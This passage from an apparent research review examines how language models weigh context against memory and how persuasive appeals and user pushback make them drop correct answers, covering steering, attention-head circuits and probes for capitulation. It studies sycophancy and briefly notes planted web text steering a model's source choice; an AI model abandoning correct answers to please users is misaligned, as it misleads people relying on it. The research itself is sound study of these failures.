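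If a sentence in the prompt can move a model from one extreme to the other along Minder and colleagues' direction, the model's value on that direction is probably a temporary state that each prompt sets. A lasting disposition would be the model's default value when the prompt doesn't name a source. A more direct test of persuadability would be to compare that default between models and check whether it predicts how often they follow documents.

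### Settings between the extremes

Minder and colleagues used only two settings for each model, so their results cannot show whether the model's preference shifts abruptly or gradually between them. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) continuously varied the strength of a direction added to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They built this direction without any instructions, by comparing activations for a question on its own with those for the same question after a false passage. They used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly alone and incorrectly after the passage. The difference between the two mean activations gave a direction pointing from context towards memory, which they added at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.

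As Lou and colleagues increased the strength, the share of answers from memory rose smoothly and the share from the context fell in all four models. These averages would be smooth even if the answer to each question flipped abruptly at its own threshold, so they do not prove that a model relies on the context to an intermediate degree for any one question. Lou and colleagues caution that individual answers do not all change smoothly, although some pass through a mixed or hesitant stage.

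Better evidence of gradual change comes from *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026), which tracked the probabilities of competing answers as the steering strength went from −3 to 3. The answers came from three sources: the model's original memory, the context, and a small set of add-on weights containing newer facts. The researchers used separate directions for the context and the add-on weights, rather than a single scale from memory to context, and probability moved towards the source whose direction they added. Gradual control also extends beyond factual questions. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), changing the steering strength reduced or increased how much altering a scenario affected a model's moral judgement.

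One of Lou and colleagues' experiments bears on whether such steering changes the evidence weight. They strengthened the contextual evidence in four steps, labelled 1, 2, 4 and 8. Without steering, Llama's share of answers from memory fell from 33.7 to 17.1 per cent between the first step and the last, a drop of 0.90 in log-odds. With steering towards memory, it fell from 56.8 to 47.9 per cent, a drop of 0.36. If steering had only raised the starting beliefs, the two drops should have been about equal, so the result looks more like a reduced evidence weight. Steering towards the context did not have the opposite effect, since the share of answers from the context rose by 1.04 in log-odds without steering and by 0.87 with it. These comparisons are rough because each rate averages over many questions with different starting beliefs.

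Steering towards memory may work for another reason. Because the direction comes from comparing prompts with and without a passage, adding it may make the model act as if it had not read the passage, rather than as if it had read and distrusted it. Lou and colleagues tested for this by building control directions from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant. On one set of questions, the original direction raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9 to 86.5 per cent, but the controls also raised it to 72.6 and 74.0 per cent. Steering towards the context was more specific. On the same questions, the original direction raised the share of answers from the context from 81.7 to 96.5 per cent, while the controls reached at most 84.4 per cent. Lou and colleagues are right to conclude that their direction captures more than the presence of a context, but on these questions that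 presence accounts for most of the shift towards memory.

### Other models and other tasks

Lou and colleagues also reran Minder and colleagues' method on Qwen3-8B for comparison, which is the closest thing to a replication in a newer model. The table shows how often answers came from the intended source on questions with altered passages.

| Answers from the intended source (%) | Memory: unsteered | Memory: Minder's method | Memory: Lou's method | Context: unsteered | Context: Minder's method | Context: Lou's method |
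|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

Minder's method shifted all four models in both directions, but some of the shifts were small. In Qwen3-8B, it added only 4.3 percentage points to the share of answers from memory. The questions and scoring differ from those in the original experiment, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the small shifts suggest that the direction influences the choice between context and memory without fully controlling it.

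Results on other kinds of task are uneven. When Lou and colleagues applied their direction to questions with deliberately false retrieved documents, Llama's score for using those documents rose from 62 to 82 per cent, but the gains on two tests of following written rules were only 1.4 and 0.4 points. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested steering on programming tasks where the prompt contradicted what a model had learned about code. Success depended on the task and on which source the researchers wanted the model to use. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), researchers followed Minder and colleagues' procedure to try to make models rely less on answers that their training made likely. It had almost no effect, and other steering strengths only lowered accuracy.

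The choice between context and memory is also hard to assign to particular components. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which attention heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could swap roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

Even where steering succeeds, the model may not use the direction when nobody intervenes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by changing how authoritative a false claim sounded. For example, they presented the claim that the grass is purple as definite in one prompt and as an unverified rumour in another. Qwen2.5-7B followed authoritative claims 90 per cent of the time and rumours 14 per cent of the time. This test is closer to persuadability than an order to use or ignore the context, because the model has to judge the claim without being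 told whether to follow it.

Shih and colleagues built an authority direction from prompts whose claims were true, so that it would not just reflect which of two conflicting answers the model chose. They then swapped the values along this direction between matched prompts at eight layers, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. Since these values had arisen in ordinary runs, any effect on the answer suggests that the model normally uses them. They measured the effect as a percentage of the gap between authoritative claims and rumours, adding the effect of raising authority in one prompt to that of lowering it in the other, so complete control would score 200 per cent. The swap scored 68 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 30 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions had almost no effect. On average, changing one prompt therefore reproduced about 34, 28 and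 15 per cent of the effect of authority in the three models. The direction contributes to the choice, but most of the effect must arise in other ways.

The direction also transferred poorly between topics. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction built from such questions closed 57 per cent of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, while one built from questions about colours closed 9 per cent. But when the researchers took values from the colour prompts and inserted them along the materials direction, this closed 68 per cent of the gap. The model seems to represent authority on similar scales for the two topics but along different directions. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that a shared non-linear representation underlies both.

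In another of their experiments, reading a property was easier than controlling it. Using a direction from questions about US states, they could distinguish authoritative claims from rumours almost perfectly on questions about countries, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. A direction from the country questions worked equally well on the state questions. But exchanging values along a direction taken from the other set of questions barely changed which source the model followed. They changed only one layer at a time, so an exchange across several layers might still have an effect.

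### Dials built outside the model

Engineers can make the influence of the context adjustable without finding any such direction. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, do this with a method called CK-PLUG. At each step of a reply, it calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, with a retrieved text in the prompt and without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the text's contribution. A single parameter, α, then sets the balance:

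> score = α × log-probability without the text + (1 − α) × contribution of the text

Dividing this score by α gives the working formula without changing the ranking of the tokens. The log-probability without the text serves as the starting belief, and the evidence weight is (1 − α)/α times the model's usual one. An α of 0.5 keeps the usual weight, two-thirds halves it, and 1 removes the text's influence. At 0, only the text's contribution counts. CK-PLUG makes this adjustment only where the text makes the model less certain about the next token, which Bi and colleagues treat as a sign of conflict.

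Among Llama 3 8B's answers that matched either memory or a false text, the share that came from memory was 9.9 per cent with CK-PLUG's α at 0, 42.1 per cent at 0.5 and 71.9 per cent at 1, compared with 43.5 per cent without the method. CK-PLUG can also choose α automatically, relying more on memory when the text makes the model less certain. This raised Llama's accuracy from 43.1 to 46.7 per cent on questions that require combining several facts, but lowered it from 86.4 to 86.1 per cent on fact-checking.

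Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, use two small models to steer a large one. They train one small model to follow the context and the other to follow its memory, and subtract the second model's token scores from the first's. They then multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add the result to the large model's scores. A positive strength makes the large model follow the context more, and a negative one less. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 42.6 to 89.3 on their measure of following the context, which gives more credit for harder conflicts. Going further in either direction lowered the same model's average on a test of general knowledge, from 86.5 per cent to 83.1 at a strength of 2 and to 85.0 at −2.

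The method also works on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial model whose internals are not public. Wang and colleagues could adjust only the five most likely tokens at each step, but increasing the strength to 2 still raised the model's score for following the context from 51.2 to 93.5. They did not use the model's activations, so being able to smoothly adjust a model's reliance on context is not evidence that the model has an internal setting for it.

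## What changes inside a model when an argument wins it over?

Persuasive passages offer reasons, cite authorities or appeal to emotion, unlike the bare false claims used in tests of context against memory. Persuasion can make a model abandon an answer it gets right on its own. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in four open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

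The study used 489 factual questions with four options each. Every question came with nine appeals for the same wrong answer, called the persuasion target. Three appeals were logical, three relied on credibility and three were emotional. In the comparison prompt, a neutral sentence replaced the appeal. Although the system prompt told the models to put accuracy before agreement, the appeals led to wrong answers in 34 per cent (Gemma) to 63 per cent (OLMo) of the cases where a model had answered correctly without one.

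### A few heads that copy an answer

To find the components responsible, Sun and colleagues patched each one's output from the neutral prompt into the prompt with an appeal, and scored it by how much this helped:

> patching score = average of (probability of the correct answer after patching − probability before patching)

Most components scored close to zero. In Llama, patching just one of the 1,024 attention heads (head 24 in layer 17) raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points, while the next best head raised it by 12.00. Each of the other models had one or two heads that stood out, and Sun and colleagues call these the decision heads.

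An appeal could change which tokens a head attends to or what information it copies from them. To separate these effects, Sun and colleagues ran a second test in which they restored only the head's attention pattern and kept the appeal's changes to the information at each token.

| Rise in probability of the correct answer (points) | Whole output restored | Attention alone restored |
|---|---|---|
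| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 head 24 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 29 head 11 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| OLMo 2 7B, layer 18 head 19 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24 head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24 head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 |

In Llama, about nine-tenths of the appeal's effect comes from changing which option the head attends to. The head then copies that option as it would any other. The head's outputs form four clusters, one for each option, arranged roughly like the corners of a tetrahedron. A successful appeal moves the output from the correct option's corner to the target's, while an unsuccessful one leaves it in place. Sun and colleagues describe this as a sharp jump rather than a gradual loss of confidence. The jump may look sharper than it usually is, because they kept only cases in which the winning option led by at least 10 points both with and without the appeal.

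### From the passage to the options

The decision heads' attention depends on what earlier layers have written at the option tokens. To find out which layers respond to the passage, Sun and colleagues removed the target's name from the appeals, changing "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator", for example, to "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept the edited appeals that no longer misled the model, then exchanged activations between the named and unnamed versions. The exchange had the most effect in a band of attention layers well before the decision heads. Much of the effect disappeared when they held the decision heads' attention fixed, so the earlier layers act largely through those heads.

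This earlier part of the circuit is less complete. Sun and colleagues picked out eight early heads in each model and copied their outputs from the named prompts into the unnamed ones. This closed 72 per cent of the gap in correct-answer probability in Llama and 66 per cent in OLMo, but only 32 per cent in Qwen and 12 per cent in Gemma. Copying in the other direction closed 63 per cent of the gap in Gemma.

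The early heads attend disproportionately to keywords, especially names. Pieces of names made up 5.5 per cent of the tokens in the passages but received 28.6 per cent of the heads' attention from the target option to the passages. More than half of that attention went to ordinary words. Sun and colleagues also tried appeals that described the target without naming it, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. Llama answered wrongly 34 per cent of the time after these appeals, compared with 47 per cent after the original ones. Qwen's rate fell from 54 to 27 per cent. The same decision heads had the highest patching scores. Much of an appeal's success therefore depends on naming an answer, but the circuit also responds to indirect references. It also operates when someone plants text in a web page to make a model choose that page as a source.

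At least in Llama and Gemma, the decision head contributes to good changes of mind as well as bad ones, so it is not specific to persuasion. Sun and colleagues took questions that a short text left open, then added the facts needed to answer them, which changed the right response from "cannot be determined" to a definite answer. Copying the decision head's output from the informative prompt into the ambiguous one produced that switch in 44.6 per cent of cases in Llama and 47.4 per cent in Gemma, but only 6.0 and 1.4 per cent for Qwen's two heads.

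Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, reached a similar conclusion using bare opinions such as "I believe the answer is (B)". As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without any social pressure. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads from layer 17 onwards mattered for both the opinions and the swaps, so they seem to retrieve answers in general. A set of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. The inputs that change a model's answer seem to act through partly different heads at first, then through a shared mechanism for choosing an answer.

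### Does the circuit contain an evidence weight?

If persuadability had a setting in this circuit, it ought to show up in how the decision heads distribute their attention. An attention head scores each token by comparing a vector computed at the current position, the query, with a vector computed at that token, the key. Sun and colleagues approximated this comparison by using just one direction on each side, which makes it a "rank-one" approximation:

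> attention score of an option = (u_q · r_final) × c × (u_k · r_option)

r_final and r_option are the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and at the option. The directions u_q and u_k come from fitting the formula to the head's scores, and c is a positive constant. The first bracket is the query-side term, which is the same for every option. The last bracket is the option-side term, which Sun and colleagues call the routing feature.

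Attention grows exponentially with the score, so the preference between two options depends on the difference between their scores:

> log of (attention to correct option ÷ attention to target) = query-side term × c × (option-side term of correct option − option-side term of target)

Sun and colleagues found that the query-side term was positive in every prompt they checked, so it can make the head's preference sharper or flatter but can't reverse the order of the options. That order depends on the option-side terms. The researchers confirmed that these terms affect the answer by removing the routing feature from all tokens and then adding a large amount of it at one option. Llama then chose that option 56 per cent of the time and Qwen 90 per cent. Chance would give 25 per cent, and random directions gave almost exactly that.

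An option-side term helps determine which answer the model gives, so it belongs to a first-order disposition and is not an evidence weight. The gap between two options without an appeal serves as the starting belief, and an appeal shifts that gap. The query-side term multiplies both the starting gap and the shift, so it is not an evidence weight either, since an evidence weight would multiply only the shift.

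To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the option-side terms favour the correct answer by 2 before the appeal, the appeal shifts the gap by −3, and the query-side term times c equals 1.

| Preference for the correct option | Without the appeal | With the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged head | 2 | −1 |
| Query-side term halved | 1 | −0.5 |
| Shift caused by the appeal halved | 2 | 0.5 |

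Halving the query-side term weakens the head's preference both with and without the appeal, but the wrong option still wins. The weaker preference could change the model's final answer, since other heads also contribute to it. Halving the shift leaves the original preference unchanged and lets the correct option win, as a lower evidence weight would.

The closest thing to an evidence weight in this circuit would therefore be how strongly the early heads convert a passage into a change at the options. Sun and colleagues did not measure this for passages of different known strengths. It may not be a single quantity, because several heads do the converting and each could respond to different words. A model could then be easy to persuade even if no single component controls its persuadability.

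### A correction that makes models harder to persuade

Sun and colleagues also used the circuit to change how persuadable the models were. They left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to the keys of each decision head:

> new key = old key + B(Aᵀh)

The head computes a token's key from the vector h. The matrix A extracts two features from h, and B turns them into an adjustment, hence the name "rank-2 correction". Training rewarded the model for attending to the correct option instead of the persuasion target, and for giving the correct answer. It also penalised changes to the probabilities the model assigned when there was no appeal. The table shows results on questions held out from training.

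| Per cent | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under persuasion, unchanged model | 53.7 | 67.6 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| Accuracy under persuasion, with correction | 75.1 | 79.9 | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| Accuracy under persuasion, correction reversed | 22.2 | 36.6 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| Answers without an appeal that stayed the same, with correction | 95.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 95.2 |

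The correction improved accuracy under persuasion by 12.30 to 41.27 percentage points and left more than 95 per cent of the models' answers to prompts without an appeal unchanged. Subtracting the correction made every model much easier to mislead. The same training on randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The test sets were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Llama's corrected accuracy runs from 65 to 85 per cent, but the gains are large. A correction trained on two kinds of appeal, such as logical and emotional, also raised accuracy on the third kind by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

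Sun and colleagues trained and tested the correction only on questions that the model already answered correctly, and every appeal supported a wrong answer. The right response was therefore always to keep the original answer. They did not test the correction on passages that argue for the truth.

The correction could have achieved these scores in several ways. It might detect false claims, which would leave good arguments as persuasive as before. It might discount any option that a passage promotes, which would lower the evidence weight for both true and false passages. Or it might strengthen whatever answer the model already favoured, which would raise the starting belief. The penalty on changed probabilities is some evidence against this last explanation, but the number of unchanged answers is not, because a model that becomes surer of an answer still gives it.

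Sun and colleagues have some evidence that the decision heads could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They trained linear probes on the inputs to the heads' keys, and these distinguished the correct option from the persuasion target with 81 to 90 per cent accuracy on new questions. But the passage always promoted the target, so the probes may have detected which option was promoted rather than which was false.

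The missing experiment would add passages arguing for the right answer to questions that a model gets wrong, then compare how often the model switches to that answer with and without the correction at its decision heads. If it switched less often with the correction, it would have gained its resistance by becoming more rigid. The correction could easily interfere with justified changes of mind, because the decision heads carry those too. Such changes are common. The models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* changed 40 to 65 per cent of their wrong answers to right ones, on average, when they received genuine evidence.

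### Conclusions count for more than reasons

The early heads' attention to names suggests that models may respond more to what a passage concludes than to the reasons it gives. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen2.5-7B's attention just before it responded to a persuasive message. In the final layer, each token of the message's conclusion received 0.63 per cent of the attention on average, and each token of the explanation only 0.03 per cent. When they masked the conclusion and left the explanation in place, the message no longer persuaded the model.

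Both results are weaker than they look. The attention figures are per token, and explanations are longer than conclusions, so the gap in total attention is much smaller. At these rates, a 20-token conclusion would receive 12.6 per cent of the attention and a 300-token explanation 9 per cent. Masking the conclusion can also remove the only statement of which answer the message supports. Zhao and colleagues caution that attention is not causal evidence.

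Their behavioural experiments are more convincing. They had one model try to persuade another and varied the text that came with the persuader's message. The message alone persuaded the other model 46.3 per cent of the time, and adding the persuader's reasoning raised this to 65.8 per cent. But adding random tokens of the same length instead raised it to 61.6 per cent, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9 per cent. Random tokens contain no evidence, so they would not have moved an ideal reasoner any further.

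An argument's content still affects whether it persuades a model. When Zhao and colleagues substituted another model's reasoning about the same question, the success rate fell to 32.4 per cent, well below the rate for the message alone. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that fuller reasoning persuaded models more often than abbreviated reasoning, although casual, assertive rebuttals could persuade them more than explicit reasoning did. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which used models as judges in legal disputes, found signs that better legal arguments won more often, but the effect was statistically significant in fewer than a third of the set-ups.

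Repeating an argument or making it longer can persuade a model about as much as giving reasons does, so a single control on how easily the model is persuaded would weaken the effect of all three.

### What happens to the original answer

When a model gives in, it might still represent the correct answer but fail to say it, or it might never form that answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *When Truth Is Overridden*, using multiple-choice questions and a user who states a wrong opinion without arguing for it. Seven models, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

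They then followed the answer through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B with a technique called the logit lens. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and feeds it straight to the model's output stage, which shows what answer the model would give if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores of the four options at each layer so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1:

> decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

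Neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead in prompts without an opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead in prompts with one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion overrides what the model has learned. But they also report that the correct answer never built a strong lead when the opinion was in the prompt. This suggests that the opinion prevented the correct answer from forming, rather than overriding an answer already there.

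Their patching experiment doesn't settle the question, because they patched layer 32, Llama's last, where the answer is nearly complete. Replacing an activation there with the one from the prompt without an opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and the reverse replacement induced agreement. At that layer, however, replacing the activation comes close to swapping one answer for another.

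Wang and colleagues also varied the user's claimed expertise from beginner to expert, which changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 per cent. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would have given more weight to an expert's. Models do respond to some signs of authority, since Shih and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B followed definite claims far more often than rumours. They may respond to how firmly a claim is worded but not to who makes it.

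The logit lens can miss a correct answer because it detects only information in a form that the output stage can use. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used additional methods on models that had given in to a majority of other agents. In all four models tested, the premise behind the model's original answer was still readable from its activations, even when the researchers had hidden that answer. The premise was also readable in agents that had never answered, so a model can work it out afresh from the question, and finding it there doesn't show that the model kept its earlier belief. Hiding the earlier answer had opposite effects on different models. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 per cent of questions when its answer was hidden and 8 per cent when it was visible, while Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

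Probes for the "true" answer need similar care, because someone using one could mistake a model's persistence for knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it without retraining after the user had replied. A measure of truth should rise only when the model arrives at the correct answer, but the probe's score also rose when the model stuck to a wrong one.

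### Following persuasion through a dialogue

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after a single message, but persuasion often takes many turns. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to track persuasion turn by turn. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 in which persuasion succeeded and 100 in which it failed. They tested the probes on other machine-written dialogues and on conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

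The probe was applied to the first turn, then to the first two turns, and so on. In the machine-written dialogues, it performed poorly until near the end and reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the second-to-last turn. In the human conversations, which average 20 turns, it performed best at turns 8, 10 and 12. Both peaks come when real or simulated people usually announce their decision. In one human conversation, the estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply when the person said "I just can't see doing that". It rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!", so the estimate partly reflects friendliness rather than agreement.

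A 3-billion-parameter model therefore represents whether someone in a text has given in, and a simple probe can detect this. But Llama was only reading these dialogues, not being persuaded itself, and the probe worked best once the person had announced a decision. Neither result shows that a model represents its own readiness to change its position. To show that, a probe would need to work on the activations of the model under pressure, before it has replied.

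## Can a probe tell that a model is about to give way to pushback?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a linear probe can predict when a model will drop a correct answer. One reports a probe that is right 99.6 per cent of the time, and the other finds almost no signal that a probe could detect.

### A near-perfect score in Gemma

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. Gemma kept a correct answer in 31 per cent of all cases and abandoned a correct answer in 21 per cent. It corrected a wrong answer in 11 per cent and stayed wrong in the rest.

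They then trained probes to recognise the dialogues in which the model dropped a correct answer. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream, at layer 15, reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. The best probe on the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, reached 97.3 per cent. Among the probes on attention heads, only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were highly accurate.

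Genadi and colleagues also used the probes' directions to steer the model, and compared the results with those from steering in random directions and from a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly.

| Correct answers dropped after pushback (%) | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
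| Random direction, MLP blocks | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Only steering the attention heads gave useful control. The effect is large in Llama, although random directions in the heads produced a third of it. The effect in Gemma is doubtful. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean Gemma dropped 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, steering the heads lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent, but on the science questions of ARC the rate fell only from 52.4 to 51.5. Llama's rates fell by 5.1 and 6.7 points on the same two tests, and on MMLU the system prompt worked just as well.

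Resisting a user seems to be partly separate from knowing the truth. Earlier research had found "truthful" directions in attention heads. Steering Gemma along these made its answers more accurate but did not reduce how often it dropped them when users pushed back. Genadi and colleagues also measured how closely the two kinds of direction align within each head. The average was −0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Of the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy, about a third were also among the top 32 for truthfulness.

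### Almost nothing in two smaller models

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about probes. It tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on trivia questions. After a model answered correctly, the user pushed back in one of four scripted ways, each in a separate conversation.

| Correct answers changed to wrong ones (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
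|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt ("Are you sure?") | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Other people disagree | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Claimed expertise | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| Emotional appeal | 37.7 | 52.4 |
| All four | 41.8 | 43.1 |

Bare doubt worked best on Qwen, and emotional appeal worked best on Llama. To check that this was not chance, Aamir and Bin Adil looked at questions where only one of the two succeeded. Bare doubt succeeded in 32 of 45 such cases for Qwen, and emotional appeal in 32 of 40 for Llama. Llama also withdrew its answer without giving another in 8.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.4 per cent for Qwen. When the first answer was wrong, the same pushback led to the right one only 12.5 per cent of the time in Qwen and 14.0 per cent in Llama.

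These figures depend on careful grading. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but abandons it. Only searching for the correct answer would have understated capitulation by 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, so the researchers had a language model judge which answer each reply settled on.

For the probe, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after the pushback and before the reply. They used questions on which some kinds of pushback had succeeded and others had failed. For each question, they computed a difference-in-means direction from holding firm to giving way, then averaged these directions across questions. Comparing conversations about the same question cancels out its topic and difficulty.

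They decided in advance that the direction had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions not used to build it, and beat scores from shuffled labels by a clear margin. The best scores were 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. As a control, they used the same procedure to find a direction separating prompts with pushback from prompts without it, and it scored 1.000 in both models.

Even the probe's AUROC of 0.582 may have little to do with how ready the model is to yield. Some kinds of pushback succeed more often than others, so a probe could beat 0.5 just by detecting which kind the user used. Ranking conversations by kind alone, using the counts behind the table, gives an AUROC of about 0.56 in Qwen and 0.57 in Llama, roughly as good as the probe.

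### How noise can score 0.81

Before the full experiment, Aamir and Bin Adil ran a pilot on Qwen with 26 conversations in which the model gave way and 26 in which it held firm. When they scored the direction on the same conversations they had used to build it, its AUROC was 0.81. Almost any labelling of the conversations would have produced a high score, because each activation in Qwen consists of 1,536 numbers and there were only 52 examples.

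To see why, suppose the activations were pure noise. Each example makes up one twenty-sixth of its own group's average and no part of the other group's. In a single dimension this hardly matters. Across many dimensions, however, an example's random pattern matches itself in every one of them, while its matches with other examples mostly cancel. Every example therefore ends up a little closer to its own group's average than to the other, and the difference between the averages seems to separate the groups. For noise, the score is roughly:

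> AUROC on the examples used to build the direction ≈ Φ(√(k ÷ n))

Here n is the number of examples in each group, k is the number of independent dimensions, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve. If all 1,536 dimensions were independent, 26 examples per group would give a score of almost exactly 1. In real activations the dimensions are correlated, so k is much smaller. At the layer the researchers selected, the pilot scored 0.79, which corresponds to a k of about 17. With the same k and the 143 and 212 conversations of the full experiment, the formula predicts 0.62, which matches the actual score. The calculation is rough because conversations about the same question are not independent, but it shows that noise could have produced the whole apparent signal.

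Two checks expose the problem. The first is to hold out whole questions. The researchers removed every conversation about one question, rebuilt the direction from the rest, scored the removed conversations, and repeated this for each question. Removing one conversation at a time would not have been enough, because the remaining conversations about that question begin with the same text. With whole questions held out, the pilot's score fell from 0.81 to 0.53.

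The second check is to shuffle the labels. Aamir and Bin Adil randomly reassigned "gave way" and "held firm" among the conversations about each question and reran the entire procedure, 20 times in all. The shuffled scores for Qwen averaged 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035, which puts the threshold of two standard deviations above the average at 0.574. Qwen's real score of 0.582 just cleared it. Llama's score of 0.548 fell short of its own threshold of 0.581, so it can't be distinguished from the scores obtained with shuffled labels.

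### Three explanations that fall short

Model size matters, but it cannot explain all of the disagreement, because two studies got opposite results in the same model. In November 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil repeated their test on eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of pushback. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer passed. Qwen2.5 scored 0.617 at 3 billion parameters, 0.778 at 7 billion and 0.720 at 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.710. One of the models that failed was Llama 3.2 3B, in which Genadi and colleagues had found a pattern of probe accuracy similar to Gemma's.

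Aamir and Bin Adil had only looked in the residual stream, so their November study scanned every attention head, up to 1,920 in one model, in case the signal was there. The best of so many heads will score well by luck, so they compared it with the best head in each shuffled run. They found nothing in the heads that the residual stream had not already suggested. In any case, Genadi and colleagues' 99.6 per cent came from the residual stream.

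The samples were also small. In September, only 48 questions in Qwen and 40 in Llama had produced both outcomes. A test on so few questions could miss a weak signal, but it should not miss one strong enough for near-perfect accuracy.

The November study also checked whether the larger models use the direction. Removing it from Qwen 7B's activations at every layer lowered the share of correct answers that became wrong by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter. Removing the direction that had failed in Qwen 1.5B, or the one that had barely passed in Llama 8B, had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a better probe score predicts a causal role. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for Qwen 1.5B, from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, includes the 4.8-point fall found in the 7B model.

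Behaviour changed more gradually with model size than the probe scores did. Qwen 0.5B was five times as likely to drop a correct answer as to fix a wrong one. This ratio fell steadily with size, to 0.7 in Qwen 14B. The researchers had wrongly predicted that pushback would do more harm than good at every size.

### Before the reply or after it

The most likely explanation is that the two teams' probes read different parts of the conversation. Aamir and Bin Adil used the last token of the prompt in both their studies, so their probes had to predict what the model would do. Genadi and colleagues don't specify in their methods or implementation appendix which token they used or how they split the examples between training and validation. They label each dialogue by the model's second answer and describe the probes as distinguishing sycophantic from non-sycophantic outputs, which suggests that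 the probes read text that already included that answer.

The paper's own illustration also suggests that the probe relies on the model's second reply. It shows two dialogues from the dataset with the same question, first answer and pushback. The model retracts its answer in one and repeats it in the other. Activations in these models depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so before the second reply they would be identical in the two dialogues, and no probe could tell them apart. If the dataset contains many such pairs, the probe can only have reached 99.6 per cent by using activations from the reply.

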